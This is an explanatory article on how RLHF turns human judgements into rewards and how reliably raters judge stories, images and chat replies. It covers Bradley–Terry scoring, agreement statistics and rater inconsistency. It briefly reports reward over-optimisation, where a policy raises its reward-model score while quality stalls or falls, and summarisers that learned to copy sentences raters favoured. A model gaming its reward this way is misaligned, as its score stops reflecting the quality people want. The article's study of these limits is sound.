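# Reinforcement learning from human feedback when people cannot reliably judge quality

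## How human judgements become a reward, and what a missing standard changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to earn a higher numerical reward. In chess, the rules determine whether the model has won, drawn or lost, and that result sets the reward. Nobody has a comparable rule for scoring a helpful answer or a good story, so developers collect judgements from people, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward.

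*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of simulated robots or Atari games and said which clip was better, typically taking three to five seconds to answer. With about an hour of these answers, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement that most people can recognise but few could define in joint angles. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language models that continued passages from books and summarised articles. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with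 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) catalogues the weaknesses of RLHF, which was by then the usual way to finish training a language model. It separates faults that better practice can reduce, such as raters' careless mistakes, from faults that no version of RLHF can fully remove. The second group includes two problems with the reward itself: it is difficult to express even one person's values as a reward, and a single reward cannot represent a varied society. Both problems are especially visible with stories, poems and images, because people often have no agreed standard for judging them.

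### From two stories to a trained model

Ouyang and colleagues include a sample prompt for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. In a hypothetical example, a language model writes two versions. The plain one begins: "The bear walked down to the water. A seal was already there." The ornate one begins with the bear descending to "the murmuring hem of the sea" under "a sky of bruised pearl". The bear returns home in both. A data company pays raters for each pair of stories they compare, and they skim these two in under a minute before choosing the better one.

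Developers start with a model trained to predict text, usually fine-tune it on example answers written by people, and have it write several answers to each prompt for people to judge. This model, called the policy, is the one RLHF later changes. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who mainly wrote example answers and ranked four to nine of the model's answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

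The developers then fit the reward model to these comparisons. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer, instead of the next word. The developers adjust this copy until the answers people chose tend to get higher numbers than the answers they passed over.

Finally, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Raters don't steer this stage directly. The roughly 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels. If the reward model has learned to reward bruised-pearl skies, the policy will produce more of them. Developers also subtract a penalty from the score as the policy drifts from the model it started as, partly because the reward model is accurate only for text resembling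 what people judged. Without this or a similar limit, training leads to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's answers and repeat the cycle.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the same comparisons can train a policy without a separate reward model. The method, DPO, uses the policy itself to score answers. An answer's implicit score is a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that the policy now gives the answer divided by the probability that the starting model gave it. Training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. DPO also avoids the reinforcement-learning loop, but it still depends on the raters and on the usual assumption about how they choose.

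### From choices to scores

That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Christiano and colleagues compare reward scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If two outputs have equal scores, raters are equally likely to prefer either. A gap of 1 means that raters prefer the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

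The reward model's first scores are poor, and training improves them by lowering a loss, which measures how badly the scores predicted people's choices. For each comparison,

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores the ornate story 1 point above the plain one. Each vote for the ornate story then adds 0.31 to the loss, and each vote for the plain one adds 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss. If the only data were 100 votes on this pair, 73 of them for the ornate story, the best-fitting gap would be almost exactly 1, so the share of votes determines the distance between the scores.

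For that conversion to make sense, each output must have a single score that all raters share. Raters can then disagree only by chance, since they all choose with the same odds. The formula also ties separate comparisons together. If the ornate story beats the plain one 73% of the time, and a third story beats the ornate one 73% of the time, the third must beat the plain one 88% of the time. Real raters may not meet these conditions. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert notes that their preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, can be circular when the options are complex, and span many qualities that a reward model reduces to one number.

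The scores also have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to every score leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so comparisons cannot show where "good" begins. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention, at the average score of the example answers from their contractors. Rafailov and colleagues point out that even adding a different constant for each prompt changes no predictions. Comparisons between bear stories therefore cannot show whether the winner is as good as a decent ghost story, and both bear stories may be bad. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that, in RLHF data generally, the chosen answer is often just better than the others shown.

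### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Random errors, such as hitting the wrong key or losing track halfway through the second story, favour neither story on average. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them in their reward model by assuming that one answer in ten is a random click. On that assumption, a story that every attentive rater prefers gets 95% of the votes, and a true preference of 73% shows up as about 71%. The gap shrinks a little, but the preferred story stays ahead, and more votes make its lead clearer. The typical sampling error on such a share is about 4 percentage points with 100 votes and less than half a point with 10,000.

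Systematic bias is a tendency among raters to favour the same feature, and collecting more judgements does not remove it. Ziegler and colleagues probably encountered it when they used 60,000 human judgements to train models to summarise articles. The models learned to copy whole sentences, and raters preferred the results even to reference summaries written by people. The researchers suggest that some raters may have looked for copied sentences as a quick check on accuracy. Ten times as many raters using the same shortcut would have shown the same preference, with a smaller margin of error.

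Hurried raters of the bear stories might likewise take rare words as a sign of skill. But we can call that a bias only if we have some idea of what they should have chosen. A patient reader can check a summary against the original article, but a story comes with only a prompt. A preference for ornate stories could be a shortcut that the raters would reject after a slower reading, or they may just like ornate writing.

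### A sum, a unit test and a story

The answer to 17 × 24 is 408, whatever raters think. A unit test can likewise check a sorting function by running it on a known input and comparing the result with the expected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such checks. As *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) explains, it replaces the learned reward model with a verification function, so the policy earns a reward only for a verifiably correct response. Stories cannot be checked this way because writing tasks, in the words of *StoryAlign* (2026), "lack standardized solutions and are inherently subjective".

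Parts of a writing task can still be checkable. A program can confirm that every sentence of a poem about a goldfish starts with the letter g (one of Lambert's examples), and a careful reader can confirm that the bear in a story gets home. Such checks rule out stories that don't meet the prompt, but it is harder to judge which of the remaining stories is better.

Verifiable rewards have replaced RLHF for many purposes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls them the dominant approach for building reasoning models, which work through problems at length, and agentic systems, which act on a user's behalf. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on verifiable rewards. RLHF's particular role in that process is to teach style and preferences that are hard to quantify.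 Some researchers are also trying to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks by having an AI judge score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

Developers still use preference data. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", but does not specify whether people or AI models expressed the preferences. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. Some developers run an RLHF stage without hiring raters. The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes its prompts from an older public dataset and its rewards from a reward model that others had already trained. Such a recipe still relies on the judgement of quality built into the reward model, and inherits any faults that model has.

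### Four situations behind a split vote

Suppose 60 of 100 raters pick the ornate story. The Bradley–Terry fit scores it 0.41 higher than the other story. Quite different facts about the raters can produce that gap.

Sometimes a correct answer exists, but some raters fail to find it. Suppose the prompt requires the bear to leave the beach, but in the ornate story it never does, and a lush last paragraph hides the omission. A rater who skims the story and reports that it follows the prompt is wrong, and anyone can confirm this by reading to the end. Raters can also miss errors when they aren't rushed. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who checked a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with as much time as they wanted.

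Raters may also share a standard that they cannot put into words, as people do with the backflip. A group of editors might all find the ornate story overwritten, and agree about most of the next twenty pairs, but be unable to state a rule that a stranger could apply. Their votes split because each editor applies the standard inconsistently, especially when two texts are close in quality. Something like this may explain a result from Ziegler and colleagues, who tested their own agreement on choices among four texts. They picked the same one about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing. They noted that disagreement persists even among people who understand the task the same way and try to be consistent.

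Sixty readers who love ornament and forty who hate it would produce the same tally without any of them making an error. Casper and colleagues object that current techniques treat such differences in taste as noise, so the majority wins. The policy then learns to write ornate stories for everyone.

Some raters have no formed preference but answer anyway, because they are asked to and their pay depends on it. If 20 raters firmly prefer the ornate story and the other 80 click at random, the expected count is again 60. A form that only lets raters pick one of the two stories records these guesses as preferences. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare, and left the incomparable pairs out of the data.

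The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem may not help with another. More time and better tools help a rater who has missed an answer, but they don't reconcile readers with different tastes. Collecting more votes from people with no view mostly measures their guessing more precisely.

An answer key can catch only missed answers, because it needs answers that are correct whatever the raters say. For example, a story's last paragraph either brings the bear home or leaves it on the beach, so a developer can include pairs that differ on this and count each rater's errors. An unspoken standard has no such independent reference. A developer could compile a key from the editors' verdicts, but it would only measure whether a rater agrees with the editors, and it would reproduce any fashion they share. Different tastes would each need a different key, and a rater who had not formed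 a preference before being asked had none to record in a key.

A single agreement rate also can't distinguish the four situations. Casper and colleagues collect rates from 63% to 77% across three well-known RLHF projects, counting both agreement among raters and agreement between raters and researchers. Any of the four situations, or a mixture of them, could produce rates in that range. To learn more, developers have to show the same pair to several raters, and to the same rater twice.

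## Checking whether raters agree with each other and with themselves

Before paying for tens of thousands of judgements, a developer can run a small pilot to find out how stable the judgements are. For story pairs like the two about the bear, the pilot might have five raters and 200 pairs. Every rater judges every pair, which shows how often they agree with one another. A few days later, each rater judges 60 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. Twenty of these are unchanged, 20 have the two stories in swapped positions, and 20 have a reworded question. The repeats add 300 judgements to the original 1,000.

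The developer has to compare raters' answers when a pair is repeated unchanged, with the stories swapped, and with the question reworded. A rater who always clicks the story on the left will choose the same story every time a pair comes back unchanged, and the other story every time the positions are swapped. If the developer swapped every repeat, a weaker preference for the left would look like ordinary inconsistency. The developer also needs the unchanged pairs as a baseline for judging the effect of rewording, since some raters would have changed their answers even if the question had stayed the same.

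A reworded question must still ask for the same thing. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether RLHF data reflect real preferences, gives examples of good and bad rewordings. "Is this response helpful?" can become "Does this response assist the user effectively?", but changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" adds a criterion. With stories, "Which story did you enjoy more?" is probably a different question from "Which story is better?"

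Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items in the bulk collection, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting at least 15–20 repeats per rater. At 50 cents a judgement, 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Twenty repeats are usually enough to identify a rater who guesses, since a guesser would match about 10 of them and a steady rater perhaps 18. They are too few to distinguish a rater who repeats 80% of choices from one who repeats 90%, because the typical sampling error is 7 to 9 percentage points.

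| Check | What a poor result can reveal | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Several raters judge the same pair | Disagreement, whatever its cause | Errors and biases that the raters share |
| The same rater sees the pair again, unchanged | Guessing, wavering or a changed standard | Fixed habits, such as always clicking left |
| The same rater sees the stories in swapped positions | A lean towards one position | Any bias that has nothing to do with position |
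| The same rater answers a reworded question | Answers that depend on the wording | A misreading that both wordings allow |

A rater can pass all of these checks while judging something other than quality. Someone who takes "better" to mean "richer in description" will pick the ornate bear story both today and next week, whether it appears on the left or the right, and under either wording. If all five raters read the question that way, they will also agree with each other. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. To find such differences, a developer can interview raters about their choices, or test statistically whether different groups of raters respond differently to particular items.

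Pushing raters towards agreement can make their judgements less valid. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recount how researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes by level of violence. The researchers focused on getting high agreement between raters and achieved it, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action crime series.

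### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who toss coins to choose between two stories will agree half the time, so a raw agreement rate looks better than it is. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two raters, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater picks each option. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If each rater picks the left story half the time, p_e is ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½. An agreement rate of 73% then gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46, and a rate of 60% gives 0.20.

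Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly all the answers are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how AI models use a person's stated preferences, two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. The sample contained too few doubtful pairs to show whether the annotators could recognise one, so the kappa of 0 does not mean they did badly. It therefore helps to report the raw agreement rate and the frequency of each answer alongside kappa. When raters compare two stories, randomising which one appears on the left keeps the numbers of "left" and "right" answers roughly balanced.

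Related measures work for larger groups of raters. Kraus and Kroll recommend Fleiss' kappa when every rater sees every item and Krippendorff's alpha when raters see different items. Alpha can also account for how far apart ratings are, so that a 4 and a 5 count as closer than a 1 and a 5. For both measures, 0 again means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Some self-agreement also happens by chance. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed. All the repeat ratings fell within one point of the originals. This is a lenient test, since two ratings picked at random would be that close 52% of the time, but a perfect pass rate is still a good result. The same people agreed much less with each other, with an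 alpha of 0.61 for similarity of form, 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The raters seem to have had fairly steady but different ideas of what makes two texts alike in meaning.

### Rates for chat, stories and images

The agreement rates usually quoted for RLHF come from early work on general text. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 76% for summarisation and 73% for instruction-following. If raters pick each of the two options equally often, those rates correspond to kappas of 0.52 and 0.46. More recent general data show similar agreement, with human raters in *TaP* (2025) agreeing close to 80% of the time on a sample of 300 prompts.

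Agreement varies with the subject even when the procedure stays the same. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) covers 5,651 pairs of long AI-written reports, each judged by three experts. The experts agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.43. Kappa was 0.50 for reports on law and regulation, 0.48 for science and technology, 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. One would expect lower agreement on the arts, although the experts were judging reports about the arts rather than works of art.

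*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports higher agreement on stories than most of the chat data show. Three expert raters compared stories from a newly trained model with stories from its baseline, and pairs of raters agreed on 76.8% to 84.8% of their overall preferences. These rates may be high because one model usually wrote the better story, which would make many of the comparisons easy, so they don't show that people agree more about fiction than about summaries. Raters who favour the same model also agree more often by chance, which kappa corrects for. An agreement rate of 80% gives a kappa of 0.60 if raters choose each model equally often, but 0.52 if each rater picks the new model 70% of the time.

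Agreement between people judging images varies widely, depending largely on the question. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), people chose which of two images better matched a description, when one was correct and the other was typical of the subject but wrong. The average kappa between raters was 0.68. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to compare AI-generated posters, logos and other graphic designs, and found an alpha of only about 0.19. By their measures, designers agree about design roughly as much as people agree about food or films.

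An alpha this low could mean that the designers were choosing at random. To test this, Zhu and colleagues compared the real rankings with what five people ranking four designs at random would produce. They measured how closely the rankings matched, how large the majorities were, and how often the majority's choices went in a circle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A). On each of the nine criteria, at least two of these measures differed from the random result. The designers were therefore not just guessing, but the tests do not show how much of their disagreement was noise and how much was taste.

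Some published agreement figures describe only the data left after filtering. *HPSv3* (2025), a project on predicting people's preferences among images, set an agreement threshold of 0.9 for images that 9 to 19 experts had scored. Readers can learn little from such a threshold about how often people agree before contested images are removed.

### What averaging can repair

If raters agree only weakly, the obvious remedy is to hire more of them and average their scores. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much this helps. If one rater's scores have reliability ρ, meaning that the scores of two such raters correlate at ρ, then the average of k raters has reliability

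ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.2, the average of 16 raters' scores has a reliability of 3.2 / 4 = 0.8. This follows if 20% of the variance in each rater's scores comes from a judgement that all raters share and 80% from individual variation. Averaging 16 raters leaves the shared variance at 0.2 and divides the individual variance by 16, from 0.8 to 0.05. The shared part is then 0.2 out of 0.25, or 80%.

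The formula treats every difference between raters as random error. If raters differ in taste, the average of a larger panel describes the group more reliably but does not better predict what any one reader likes.

In *XPASS-Vis*, Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues (2026) had 129 people rate artworks, fashion photographs and landscape videos on a seven-point scale, and showed each person 12 items from each category twice. Reliability between people was 0.24 for art, 0.19 for fashion and 0.23 for landscapes. A person's first and second ratings of the repeated items correlated at 0.57 to 0.59.

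By the formula, art needs about 13 raters to reach a reliability of 0.8. Yet people matched their own earlier ratings much better than they matched each other's. Roughly interpreted, 24% of the variation in art ratings was common to everyone, 33% was specific to the individual and stable between viewings, and 43% changed between viewings. Some of the individual part may reflect generous or harsh use of the scale instead of taste, and the researchers had already removed the least reliable raters. Even so, under the formula's assumptions, the average of an unlimited number of raters would correlate only about 0.49 (the square root of 0.24) with one person's art ratings, which is lower than the correlation with that person's own earlier ratings.

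A highly reproducible average can therefore hide a lot of disagreement. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of people's preferences about advertisements in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its data into random halves and compared the average preferences in each. The reliability was about 0.97. Another sample of similar people would probably produce nearly the same averages, but two people from that sample could still disagree often.

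Averaging ratings may be especially misleading for unusual work. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) cites a finding from an online photography competition that the pictures that divided voters most tended to be unconventional, for example in their use of technique. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model that scores how attractive images are, was trained on average scores. An average cannot distinguish a photograph that half the voters love and half dislike from one that everybody finds ordinary.

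A rater's standard can also change over time. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person re-rated a set of images after six months, and the weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54. The researchers looked at images whose scores had changed and concluded that the rater had become more sensitive to errors in representation. If they are right, the second ratings were more careful than the first, and averaging the two rounds would mix two standards.

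When raters compare the same responses again, their weak preferences are the most likely to change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. Their "slightly better" choices were inconsistent enough that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. This makes the test less noisy but excludes close calls, which may be common when the stories are competent.

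### Answers without a settled preference

Some raters judge inconsistently because they had no preference until someone asked for one. In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research to argue that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine judgements. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some policy questions correlated poorly from one interview to the next, which suggested that many of them had no opinion to report. People give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option can change a survey's results dramatically.

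A constructed preference is an answer that someone builds on the spot from whatever is most noticeable. People choose differently when they hear that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that it has a 10% mortality rate, although the facts are the same. They may also choose one option over another and then score the other higher. A reader might pick the ornate bear story when its images stand out and the plain one when its pace does. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such answers contain information. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, whereas someone with a non-attitude has no underlying preference.

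The researchers looked for both in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. A program found pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had scored, and the researchers called a pair inconsistent if the scores were 15 or more points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

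Neither percentage measures only how often raters are inconsistent with themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies, so some of the other gaps may reflect real differences between the replies. An appendix also gives a rate of about 55% for a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, so the result depends heavily on which pairs one counts. The PluriHarms figure comes from 100 people's ratings of seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a gap in the ratings was reasonable.

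The remaining three pairs are more informative because each made the same request in different words. In these pairs, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. The average rating for that request also changed with the wording, from 79.6 to 64.7. Two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software had almost identical averages, 48.2 and 49.3, even though 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points. The individual changes cancelled out in the software pair but not in the reactor pair, where hiring more raters would not have removed the effect of the wording.

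Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which one person had scored exactly the same prompt and reply from the same model at least 15 points apart. They read each case and judged the likely cause:

| Judged cause | Cases | Example of one person's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A routine reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
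| Measurement artefact, such as careless reading | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. This is partly a result of their method, which sorted cases by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They acknowledge that other people might sort borderline cases differently. In the case closest to creative writing, a user asked for a small story about chicken and dumplings, and the model responded with advice about a cookbook. The same person scored this response at 100 and at 50. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the advice might seem either helpful or off-topic. One could equally call the 100 a mistake, since the model didn't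 write the story the user asked for.

The 44 cases cannot show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for having divergent scores. They also don't provide much evidence about art. Taste in stories could be less stable than opinions of chatbot replies, or more stable if readers have strong likes and dislikes. A developer would have to collect repeat ratings of stories to find out.

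### From unstable ratings to different labels

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency changes the labels a developer would end up with. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random. A low ratio meant that the person gave similar ratings to prompts on the same theme, which the researchers took as a sign of consistency.

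The more consistent half of the raters rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half did. The researchers simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and labelling it harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, they report that the label changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent raters voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent ones did.

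The result shows that the choice of raters affects the labels, but it is weaker evidence that the filtered labels are better. A careful rater who distinguishes a mild privacy question from a serious one will have more variance within the privacy theme, and so may look inconsistent. A small panel's majority label also changes easily on close calls, regardless of which raters are chosen, and the paper does not compare the result with a random half of the raters. The researchers did not train reward models on the filtered data, and they call the effect on such models an open question.

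One objection to their argument is that a richer version of the Bradley–Terry model could handle unreliable answers by estimating a separate error rate for each rater and each item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are possible, but reply that different faults need different treatment. They say a developer should discard or give less weight to a non-attitude, interpret a constructed preference in light of how the question was put, and rewrite instructions that confuse people. They add that the less consistent raters leaned towards leniency, whereas standard noise models assume that errors fall evenly around a true score. The leniency result depends on their disputable measure of consistency, but their point about treatment holds up better. Also, if each rater judges each pair only once, even a sophisticated model has little data to distinguish someone with no view from someone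 with an unusual taste.

Inattention is unlikely to explain all of the raters' inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and rated unambiguous items consistently, and that they varied with the wording and the type of content. However, a score of 10 for a friendly greeting could still be a slip.

Repeats alone cannot settle the matter, as a model from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, makes clear. In the model, a rater judges a share η of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. Even when careful, the rater has no settled answer to a share δ of the pairs and in effect guesses on those too. The chance of the same choice on both occasions is

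P(same choice twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

A rater who is always careful but undecided on 40% of pairs will repeat 80% of choices, and so will a rater who has a firm view on every pair but pays attention to only 60% of them. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small, in which case the repeat rate is a good measure of effort, but δ may not be small when raters compare two competent stories.

Checking each rater's answers against a supervisor's does not solve this where tastes differ, and it takes a lot of work. Liu and colleagues estimate that, even under optimistic assumptions, a supervisor would need to check 100 to 500 answers per rater on three of the four preference datasets they studied.

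A better way to measure attention is to mix in questions whose answers are almost certain. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend making these look like ordinary questions so that raters treat them the same way. In the story pilot, a developer could pair a coherent story with a copy whose paragraphs are out of order. A rater who gets nearly all of these right but repeats only 80% of their choices when shown ordinary pairs again is probably attentive but undecided. Closer supervision would do little for that rater, but an "unsure" button would keep some of their guesses out of the data.

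## Asking for a comparison or a score

A developer can show a rater both bear stories and ask which is better, or show one story at a time and ask for a number from 1 to 10. For a pairwise comparison, the rater only has to notice a difference between the two stories and decide which one they prefer. A scalar rating takes more work because the rater has to imagine the range of stories the scale covers, place this story within it, and turn that position into a number. Without a shared standard, each rater imagines a different range.

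### Scores on private scales

Suppose two raters score stories X and Y:

| | Story X | Story Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Rater 2 | 3 | 5 |

Suppose rater 1 gives story X a 6 and story Y an 8, while rater 2, who is harsher, gives them a 3 and a 5. Both prefer Y by two points. But if rater 1 scores only X and rater 2 scores only Y, X gets the higher score, 6 to 5. A reward model fitted to those two scores would learn to score X above Y, the reverse of both raters' preference. This can happen whenever a project collects only one score per story to save money.

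A simple model of a score is

score = a + b × q + random error

where q is the story's quality in the rater's eyes, a is the rater's leniency, and b is how widely the rater spreads scores out. The two raters here agree on q and b but differ by 3 in a. Subtracting each rater's average (7 and 4) gives −1 for X and +1 for Y from both of them. The correction works because both raters scored both stories. If rater 1 had happened to get better stories than rater 2, subtracting the averages would also have removed a real difference in quality. Developers therefore need to assign stories at random, and preferably give all the raters some stories in common.

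A rater's leniency can also drift during a session. After fifty bear stories, they may be tired of bears and give them lower scores, or may have forgotten the best early ones and become easier to please. An average over the whole session doesn't correct for this. If the rater scores all of an old model's stories in the morning and all of a new model's in the afternoon, the drift will look like a difference between the models. Shuffling the stories turns most of the drift into random error, and repeating a few stories at intervals gives a rough measure of the drift.

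A rater's score also depends on the story they read just before. A competent story might get a 5 after a brilliant one and a 7 after a dull one. Showing each rater the stories in a different random order keeps this from always helping the same story.

Many people also avoid the ends of a scale, which survey researchers call central tendency bias. If a rater gives nearly everything a 5, 6 or 7, a ten-point scale has only three points in practice. Scores can also bunch near the top. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), about 80% of the scores people gave to responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, were above 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. When the researchers used people's scores to decide which of two responses was better, 40.8% of the pairs tied, while people who compared responses directly called 30.9% of pairs equal.

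### How comparisons cancel the private scale

When one rater judges both stories, the difference between their scores is

(a + b × q_Y) − (a + b × q_X) = b × (q_Y − q_X)

The leniency a cancels, and b affects the size of the difference but not which story wins. Whitehouse and Pollitt, in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, make this argument about school exams. Marks reflect how lenient or severe each examiner is, but leniency makes no difference when an examiner only decides which of two pieces of work is better. Slow drift in a rater's standards largely cancels too, because the rater reads both stories within a few minutes. Differences in taste remain, since a reader who loves ornament and one who hates it disagree about q.

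The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out in 1927 how to build a scale from such choices. He assumed that a person's impression of an item varies from one moment to the next around some average, so the item with the lower average sometimes wins, especially if the two are close. If the impressions follow a bell curve, then

P(Y preferred to X) = Φ((μ_Y − μ_X) / σ)

where μ_X and μ_Y are the average impressions, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 69% of choices favour Y, its average is half a σ higher than X's, and if 84% do, it is one σ higher. The Bradley–Terry model uses a slightly different curve and gives similar results.

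Schools use the same idea, which they call comparative judgement. Teachers read two essays at a time and pick the better one, and a program uses their choices to estimate a score for each essay. Alastair Pollitt argued that judges can produce reliable results this way without listing criteria or calibrating their scores, because the task is "intrinsically simple". *IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) draws on his argument to measure how similar experts' comments on pupils' work are. Teachers see three comments and pick the one that differs most in its ideas, because people struggle to score similarity consistently. The data preserve disagreement by recording each comment's share of the votes instead of a single winner.

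Comparative judgement would be very attractive for stories if its published reliability figures were sound. Supporters of an adaptive version, in which a program keeps pairing essays with similar estimated scores, have reported very high reliability, often higher than for conventional marking. The usual statistic is scale separation reliability:

SSR = (V − E) / V

Here V is the variance of the essays' estimated scores and E is the average squared standard error of those scores. If V is 4 and E is 0.4, SSR is 0.9.

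Tom Bramley of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment used simulations to show that adaptive pairing can inflate this figure substantially. Suppose judges compare eight equally good essays by tossing coins. After the first round, the program pairs winners with winners and losers with losers. Some essays win again by chance, and the fitted model counts each second win as a victory over a strong opponent, although the opponent was only lucky. The estimated scores spread out, V rises, and the essays appear to differ in quality. A later study of real English essays compared adaptive with non-adaptive pairing to measure the inflation. One company, Digital Assess, made its pairing less adaptive in response to such concerns, and No More Marking, the largest platform, stopped investigating an adaptive scheme.

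SSR can also be too high when judges apply different standards, as they normally do in matters of taste. Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, name split-halves reliability as the other widely used estimate. It correlates the scores from two random halves of the judges, which directly tests whether a different group would produce the same order. But individual judges can still disagree often when this correlation is high, as with the chatbot advertisements in *LLMAdBench*.

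### What a comparison hides

A single comparison does not show how much better the winner is. Collecting more votes gives a gap between the scores, but the gap depends on how consistently people choose, and people can consistently choose something they only slightly prefer. If 95 of 100 readers prefer a copy of the bear story with one spelling mistake corrected, the Bradley–Terry gap is 2.9. If 73 of 100 prefer an unforgettable story to a competent one, the gap is 1. A reward model fitted to these votes would add almost three times as much reward for the corrected spelling as for the better story.

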